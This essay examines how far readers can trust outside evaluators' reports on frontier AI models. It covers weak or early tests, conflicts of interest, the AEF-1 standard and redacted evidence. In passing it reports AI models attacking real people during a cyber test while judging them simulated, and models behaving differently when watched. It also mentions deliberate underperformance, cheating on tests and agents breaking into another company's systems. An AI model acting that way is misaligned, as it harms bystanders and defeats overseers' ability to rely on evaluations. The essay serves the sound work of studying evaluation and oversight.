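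Evaluation awareness weakens a finding that a model is dangerous much less than a finding that it is safe. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

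Models may also adapt to their audience without suspecting a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, though models answered AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants evaluators to sample models when they don't think they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

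### Testing only the finished model

Apollo has argued that testing only the final version of a model misses problems that arise earlier in its development. A developer's staff may use a model well before its release, so an earlier version may already have written code or run experiments inside the company by the time an evaluator reports on the final one.

Further training can also hide a problem from testers. When an early version misbehaves openly and the developer trains it until it stops, the training may have removed the tendency or only its visible signs, and a test of the final version may not show which. Someone who had seen the earlier versions would at least know what to look for.

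Testing early has the opposite weakness, since a model can change a lot before release. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. Two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the model improved. But the later version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had beaten.

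Ideally, an evaluator would test both early and final versions of a model, and assessors working inside the developer might be able to. In practice, evaluators are short of time and staff. AISI had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, shortly before its release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that, because of limited capacity, METR may not measure a model until some time after its release, or at all.

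### Abilities that are hard to measure

METR also has trouble making tests that are hard enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if it has tasks long enough for the model to fail. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and timing a person on a task that long takes several working days.

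When a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score depends heavily on the few that remain and on how the analyst treats them. For example, in March METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

The overall trend in time horizons is more dependable than any single score. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that no variation in method changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours might really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol drew partly on the long-term trend, which seems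 to be the stronger evidence. However, the trend describes models in general, and evaluators are often looking for a model that departs from it.

Work that requires judgment is harder still to test, because no program can mark it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. That is some evidence that models can't yet take over this part of AI research, but it relies on the opinions of one organisation's staff, and others might have scored the designs differently.

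### How long a finding stays valid

Zero Energy is the hardest of the simulated company networks that AISI uses to test whether a model can break in. AISI planted no weaknesses in it for models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two successors succeeded in every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error, so the result doesn't show what the models would do in public use.

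The finding about GPT-5.6 Sol is still true, but anyone who inferred from it that AI models can't break into a well-defended network was wrong within months. Readers easily go from a claim about one model to a claim about what AI can do, and the broader claim goes out of date much faster. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons on its mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold in a year. An insurer who writes a one-year policy based on a statement about the best current models should expect that statement to be badly out of date before the policy ends.

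A finding about a model can need revision even when the model hasn't changed. In September, another outside evaluator, Irregular, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. But someone who had treated Irregular's finding as a limit on what GPT-6 Astra could ever do would have had to revise that view in December, although the model was the same.

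### Proxy tests and direct trials

Many evaluations are proxy tests. The evaluator measures something convenient, such as how well a model answers biology questions, and uses it to infer something harder to measure, such as whether the model would help an untrained person make a virus. In a direct trial, evaluators give people the model and observe what they manage to do with it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models already scored higher than experts on written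 biology tests, yet only 4 of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

Here the proxy would have made readers more alarmed than they should have been. Weak tests can lead to false alarms as well as missed dangers, depending on what the evaluator infers from them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which written biology questions could not have predicted.

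The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it could easily have missed even a large effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference. People with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

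The result is very weak evidence of how much the models of December 2026 would help novices. Some of the novices' difficulties came from models giving them wrong technical details, and later models may make fewer such mistakes. The general warning about proxies still applies, because GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores on SecureBio's benchmarks don't measure what a novice could do with it in a laboratory. But nobody can use the 2025 trial to discount those scores by a fixed amount, because the gap between written tests and laboratory work may have narrowed since then.

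Newer direct trials cover other subjects. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The newer model made a large difference here, but optimising a program requires none of the manual skill that a biology laboratory demands.

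Direct trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last laboratory session, and by then developers had released newer models. An insurer may therefore have to choose between a quick proxy test of the model she cares about and a good trial of an older one.

### A weaker test in the base case

The base case assumed that the evaluator would catch 70% of dangerous models. Suppose some combination of these weaknesses reduces the detection rate to 30%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. If a dangerous model behaved just like a safe one in about 62% of evaluations, that alone would reduce the detection rate to 30%.

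Of the 200 dangerous models in every 1,000, the evaluator now catches 60 and misses 140. It still clears 760 safe models. Of its 900 clean reports, 140 are about dangerous models, so a model with a clean report has about a 15.6% chance of being dangerous.

| | Detection rate 70% | Detection rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the report | 20% | 20% |
| After a clean report | 7.3% | 15.6% |
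| After an alarm | 78% | 60% |
| Break-even loss, as a multiple of the benefit | 12.7 | 5.4 |

Someone who would lose 10 times as much from a dangerous model as she would gain from a safe one should have used the model after the original clean report. With the weaker test she should not, because she would expect to lose about 0.7 times what she would gain from a safe model. The evaluator could publish the same sentence in both cases.

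An insurer who only suspects that the test is weak can average the possible detection rates. If she thinks 70% and 30% are equally likely, she should use 50%, which gives an 11.6% chance of danger after a clean report. Her suspicion moves her estimate back towards the original 20% but never above it, as long as the evaluator is at least as likely to raise an alarm about a dangerous model as about a safe one.

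### How evaluators can reply

Evaluators disclose many of these limits themselves. Apollo acknowledged that GPT-5 might behave better in tests than in use, and AISI said it had switched off the safeguards on both Astra models. These disclosures are a reason to trust the evaluators and help readers avoid inferring too much from the results, but they don't make the tests more likely to catch a dangerous model.

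Evaluators can also reply that they don't rely on a single test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes combining several kinds of evidence about GPT-5. METR tested the model's abilities and used an AI system to review its reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely.

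Combining checks works well if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch 30% of dangerous models would together catch 66%. If all three came back clean, the insurer's estimate would fall from 20% to 9.1%, still slightly higher than after one clean report from a test that catches 70%. If all three miss the same dangerous models, perhaps because those models recognise every kind of test, the second and third checks add nothing and her estimate stays at 15.6%.

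Checks that rely on reading a model's reasoning may also be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume that every model is hiding something. In a December 2025 report, AISI said that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted to, but that it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS (*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026).

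The most useful reply would be to measure how often the tests detect known faults. One team can mix models that have known faults with sound ones and ask a second team to find the faulty ones without being told which they are. AISI ran a similar exercise in 2025, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. In separate work on models cheating in its tests, AISI tried its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it would miss. It treated the monitor's results as a lower bound on how often models had attempted to cheat.

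Even a small exercise of this kind would help. If testers found 14 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. In the base case, the chance of danger after a clean report would then be between about 3% and 12.5%. This range is wide, but it is based on a measurement, and evaluators could narrow it by testing more models.

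The main difficulty is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. People can only plant faults they have thought of, and a monitor that does well on cheating that people have spotted may do worse on cheating they have missed. A measured detection rate is therefore probably too high, especially for a danger as poorly understood as scheming.

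## When does a conflict of interest undermine an evaluator's word?

However good an evaluator's tests are, other people learn only what it publishes. If the evaluator would gain from a reassuring result or lose from an alarming one, readers may wonder whether its report leaves out something the tests found. Hardwig made an exception for this case, allowing a layperson to refuse to believe an expert with an interest in the outcome.

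Suppose an estate agent who will earn a commission on a house tells you that its roof is sound. Her commission is an undercutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to say this even if the roof leaks. An evaluator has a *conflict of interest* when it has a duty to report accurately but stands to gain from one particular answer, and this undercuts its word in the same way. A critic who uncovers such a conflict has shown that the report deserves less weight, but would need evidence about the AI system to show that the report is false.

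How much a conflict of interest should reduce our trust in a report depends on how likely the evaluator would have been to publish the same report if its tests had come out the other way. An analyst who once accepted a free mug from a developer has a minor conflict of interest, but she probably wouldn't hide a dangerous result because of it.

A conflict of interest can be evidence that an AI system is dangerous if the developer chose the evaluator. As an invented example, suppose developers have some idea which of their models are dangerous, and they choose an evaluator who approves everything for 20% of their safe models and 50% of their dangerous ones. If an insurer initially thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, learning that the developer chose this evaluator should raise that estimate to about 38%. A clean report should not change the estimate further, because this evaluator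 approves every model.

### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

The most obvious conflict of interest is a fee. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses whether it received funding, and never accepts money that depends on the results. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are also a form of payment. Without them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less work, though Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them.

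The need for future access probably matters more than fees, because it affects almost every evaluator and donors can't provide a substitute. Gyges points out that METR's staff know Anthropic can end their access if they cause trouble. Even an evaluator that hides nothing might respond to this pressure by choosing the milder of two defensible wordings.

An evaluator's funders may also own shares in the companies it evaluates. Coefficient Giving is a large funder of AI safety nonprofits, and according to Gyges its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and Coefficient's next $40 billion a year depends on two companies' stock-market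 listings. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

Jobs and personal ties can also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That timing would mean the investigator wasn't assessing an organisation her spouse helped to govern, but it doesn't show whether either of them expected the appointment. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social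 ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

Political pressure affects evaluators too. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes how the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". This philanthropic movement has paid for much of the work on AI safety. Evaluators who have links to it, or who hope for government work, now have a reason to avoid sounding alarmist. A government institute answers to ministers, who may want good news about an industry they are courting or bad news about one they plan to regulate.

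Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. One alternative is to use businesses that already evaluate AI systems for clients, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen. But these businesses depend on fees, and long experience in other industries has shown that fees can bias auditors.

### Evidence from pollution, bonds and drugs

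The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it $52 million, more than half for work other than auditing. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. The case shows that a well-known auditor can fail badly, but a single scandal can't show how often paying clients sway auditors or whether a different arrangement would have helped.

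An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to answering both questions. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had engineers remeasure the pollution at a random sample of plants. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

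Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Remeasurement showed that 59% did. At least 56% of the plants the auditors passed were over the limit, even if every plant they reported was too. A regulator who knew the overall rate would have learned almost nothing from being told that a particular plant had passed.

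Auditors working under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting more honest people.

Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the pay and how much from the remeasurement. That matters for AI evaluators, many of whom take no fee but still work only where a developer invites them. The Gujarat study is good evidence that the whole arrangement between an auditor and its client can make a clean report nearly worthless, but it doesn't show that refusing fees is enough to prevent this. The engineers in Gujarat could also check the truth by putting a probe in a chimney, and nobody has an equivalent test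 for whether an AI system is scheming.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses a change in who paid one rating agency to isolate the effect of payment. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In the early 1970s, investors paid Standard & Poor's for its ratings, while Moody's had already begun charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's switched to charging issuers in 1974. In a sample of about 800 bonds from 1971 to 1978, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds before the switch. Afterward, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The rise occurred among bonds that were expected to bring the agency higher fees or had weaker credit.

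Both agencies had valuable reputations for accuracy, but these did not prevent the change. The pattern also suggests looking for trouble in AI evaluation where the developer is an important partner and the model is a borderline case. A reader learns little about an evaluator's independence from its verdict on an obviously harmless model.

In medicine the bias is more modest and harder to spot. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices found the product effective about 27% more often than other studies did, and reached favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap, and the sponsored studies were, if anything, better at keeping participants and researchers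 from knowing who had received which treatment. Part of the gap may exist because companies are good at picking drugs that work, but companies can also compare a drug with a weak rival or leave disappointing studies unpublished.

An AI evaluator could mislead readers without publishing any false numbers, for instance by comparing a new model with an especially risky older one. A layperson who checks the report's wording and stated limits would probably miss this, because the report would accurately describe what the evaluator did.

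### An evaluator that is faithful half the time

Nobody has measured how much such interests affect AI evaluators, and the effects found in other fields range from modest to disastrous. But the insurer can work out how a given amount of bias would affect a report. Suppose the evaluator in the base case publishes its true result only half the time and otherwise publishes a clean report whatever it found.

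Of every 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous. The tests catch 140 of these, but the evaluator publishes only 70 of the alarms and reports the other 70 models as clean. The tests miss the remaining 60, so 130 dangerous models get clean reports, along with 780 safe ones. A model with a clean report therefore has a 130 in 910 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%, compared with 7.3% for a faithful evaluator.

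This is nearly as bad as the 15.6% that followed from a test with a 30% detection rate. A dangerous model now has only a 35% chance of leading to a published alarm, so the insurer can treat a biased evaluator with good tests as an unbiased one with worse tests. The break-even loss falls from 12.7 times the benefit to 6 times, so someone who stands to lose 10 times the benefit should no longer use the model.

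Most readers only suspect that an evaluator is biased. If the insurer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the evaluator behaves this way, and that it is otherwise faithful, the chance of danger after a clean report is 8.8%. Her suspicion is reasonable, but it should raise her estimate by only 1.5 percentage points. Critics who ignore a report because of any tie to a developer are in effect assuming that the evaluator would always have said "clean". Even on that assumption, the insurer's estimate should return to 20% and go no higher.

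A developer's power to block publication has a different effect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. If a developer used such a veto to block half of an evaluator's alarms, the clean reports that did appear would still be just as strong evidence of safety, because blocking an alarm results in no report, not a false clean one. A reader who knew that an evaluation had taken place, and that the developer blocked only alarms, should treat a missing report as an alarm, but most readers never hear that the evaluation happened.

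### Which way the interest points

The biased evaluator's alarms deserve as much belief as a faithful evaluator's, because an interest in calling models clean gives it no reason to call one dangerous. It publishes 70 alarms about dangerous models and 20 about safe ones, so a model that draws an alarm has a 78% chance of being dangerous, the same as with a faithful evaluator.

An evaluator can also be biased toward raising alarms. Suppose it depends on a funder who is very worried about AI, and half the time it raises an alarm whatever its tests found. Its alarms are then weak evidence, but its clean reports are as strong evidence as they would be without the bias. An evaluator might also be biased in both directions.

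| What the evaluator publishes | Chance of danger after a clean report | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Always its true result | 7.3% | 78% |
| Its true result half the time, otherwise "clean" | 14% | 78% |
| Its true result half the time, otherwise an alarm | 7.3% | 29% |
| Its true result half the time, otherwise "clean" or an alarm equally often | 12% | 35% |

The last row shows why readers shouldn't assume that opposite interests cancel out. If an evaluator fears losing its access and also wants to please worried donors, readers learn less from both its reassurances and its alarms than they would from a faithful evaluator's.

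People have long been more willing to believe statements that go against the speaker's interest. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements but admit some that would have exposed the speaker to loss or prosecution, on the theory that people rarely invent such statements. In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones.

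In the table, an alarm from an evaluator with an interest in reassurance is only as strong as an alarm from one that reports faithfully. It can be stronger if the evaluator drops its doubtful alarms first. Suppose it suppresses half of its alarms about dangerous models but 90% of its alarms about safe ones, because false alarms tend to rest on weaker evidence. It then publishes 70 alarms about dangerous models and 4 about safe ones, so a model that gets a published alarm has a 95% chance of being dangerous.

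Critics disagree about whether AI evaluators' interests lead them to understate risks or overstate them. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to be a check on it. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about the harms of AI. Both complaints could be right about different organisations, or about the same organisation on different questions, but they justify discounting different reports. Officials who think an evaluator speaks for people who fear AI have a good reason to discount its warnings, and by the same reasoning they should pay close attention when it finds little to worry about.

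METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, which a donor worried about AI might not have wanted to hear. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own threshold for early warning, which might have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Half of the finding therefore goes against whichever bias a reader suspects.

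It is often hard to tell what an interested party wants. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That might embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might well have liked the news. A reader would need to settle which of these mattered more before counting the estimate as for or against Anthropic's interest.

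### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard, AEF-1, for its members' work. It requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose possible conflicts, including shareholdings and staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. It also covers access, control over methods and what a report should contain. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1, as did METR's staff, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio's version of the rules lets developers request the removal of confidential business information, but does not let them hide poor results.

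In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are not independent to begin with. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

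The comparison with an oil investor's charity works well for shareholdings, but it leaves out which way a funder's interests might bias an evaluator. Such a charity would have little reason to fund people who think oil might end civilisation, whereas many donors to AI safety groups fund them because they fear AI. If those donors also own shares in Anthropic, they have two interests that may conflict, and a reader has to consider both.

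In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks for loopholes in the AEF-1 standard. His main complaint about employment is that the standard covers only staff who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a competitor. It doesn't cover someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard allows a competitor to control an evaluator, can't deal with the incentive created by future access, and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

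Bak-Coleman supports the complaint about employment with three cases, which vary in strength. In one, an evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while working on METR's assessment of the company, and the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No". That answer was correct. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the question required. The case shows that the question is bad, but not that METR hid anything.

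His second case is more awkward for METR. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose website lists him among its technical staff. He contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which evaluated OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. Cunningham had written about the move on his own website, but few people who read a risk report look up its contributors. A rule like that of *PNAS* would have made sure they were told.

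The remaining case concerns Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI, appears as a contributor in its description of the model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. The case is reasonable evidence that the standard permits such a history, but it is incomplete evidence that anyone concealed one, because Bak-Coleman does not say whether Transluce declared Hewitt's work for OpenAI.

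Bak-Coleman's example of a conflict involving competitors is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic does have influence, it would most likely make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, so a reader should discount Goodfire's warnings about OpenAI but needs to discount its reassurances very little. A big shareholder in one AI company might also want the whole industry to look safe, in which case a reader should discount the reassurances instead.

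The point about donors is the hardest for an outsider to check. METR names many of its donors, including foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A reader could look up what some of them own. But METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and its donor list doesn't show who contributed to them.

Bak-Coleman has found real gaps, and closing the ones about past jobs and job offers would take evaluators very little effort. But he goes too far in calling the evaluations clearly captured. None of his cases includes a changed finding or an omitted result, and how much a conflict of interest affects a reader's estimate depends on how often those occur.

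### METR's defence

METR's first defence is that it takes no payment from AI companies and accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It has kept at least part of that promise, since several of its critics' best examples come from METR's own statements.

METR has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, although Anthropic redacted most of the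 evidence that METR had found most informative.

These reports are strong evidence that METR doesn't always say what a developer wants, since an evaluator that approved everything would have published neither. They are much weaker evidence about what METR would do in a more serious case. A developer can tolerate criticism that its argument has gaps, and may even gain from it, because an evaluator's approval is more useful to quote if the evaluator sometimes criticizes. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to release would harm the developer far more. The bond study found the bias exactly where the most was at stake, so METR's record of smaller criticisms can't rule out bias in a case like that.

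AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to judging models. This is a serious argument, because requiring strict independence can mean settling for a less competent evaluator. Suppose a former insider's tests catch 70% of dangerous models, and the insider reports the results faithfully nine times in ten and otherwise says "clean". A complete outsider always reports faithfully, but the outsider's tests catch only 40%. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of danger is 8.8% after a clean report from the insider and 13.6% after one from the outsider.

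On these invented numbers, the insider's clean report is more informative as long as she is faithful more than about 55% of the time. So a conflict can be worth tolerating if it comes with enough skill, but this argument applies only to ties that bring skill. Years of work on frontier models might improve someone's tests, while a pending job offer or a funder's shareholding doesn't. An evaluator could employ former insiders and still bar them from assessing a company that is trying to hire them.

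Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition far more clearly than the second. It takes no cash from developers, but it uses free tokens they provide, and it can assess a developer's internal practices only if that developer gives it access. Anyone who tests an unreleased model depends on its developer in some way, so readers can't insist on complete independence and have to decide how much dependence to accept.

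### Does disclosure restore trust?

Evaluators, their critics and governments all put a lot of faith in disclosure. Canadian government guidance from ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks evaluators to disclose any potential conflicts of interest when they publish results.

The insurer can use a disclosed conflict of interest to work out which way an evaluator might lean, but seldom how far. If she learns that an evaluator depends on a developer for access, she should trust its clean reports less, but she still can't tell how often it publishes its true result. The chance of danger after a clean report would be 8% if it does so 95% of the time, and 14% if it does so half the time.

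People also tend to correct too little for a disclosed conflict of interest, and disclosure may make the speaker's advice more biased. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who had examined the jars up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 when this incentive was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed.

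The listeners who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They made worse estimates than listeners who didn't know about it, and earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate once the listener had been warned.

Unlike the anonymous advisers in the experiment, who had no reputation to protect, METR and SecureBio publish under their own names and need people to believe their next report too. An evaluator also can't inflate a finding as freely as an adviser could inflate a guess about coins, at least if it publishes its methods. But readers can easily make the same mistake as the listeners in the experiment. A reader who sees a line about free tokens at the end of a report may feel that she has taken it into account just by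 reading it.

Disclosure seems to work better if it comes early enough to change what the speaker does. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who were free to turn down a conflict did so more often when they would have had to disclose it. METR's conflict-of-interest policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, can work this way because it tells staff to write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". If the answer is yes before the work starts, METR can give the job to someone else, but if nobody asks until the report is ready, METR can only add a paragraph and leave readers to guess how large the effect was.

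The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful because the researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their readings. These changes did not depend on the regulator's skill at discounting biased reports. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar change for AI, with frontier developers paying into a common fund for assessments that the Frontier Model Forum would help start. This would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer. But the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, and a common fund would not by itself stop a developer from inviting the evaluator it expects to be lenient.

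## Can a conclusion be believed when its evidence or methods are hidden?

An evaluator with sound tests and no conflict of interest may still be unable to show readers how it reached its conclusion. METR was in this position in November 2026, when it published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment matters for safety because the faster a company's models help build their successors, the less time anyone has to find out what is wrong with them, though it doesn't judge whether any model is safe.

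METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with staff and a review of internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the team also saw forecasts of a future model's results. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team worked from records and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

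METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

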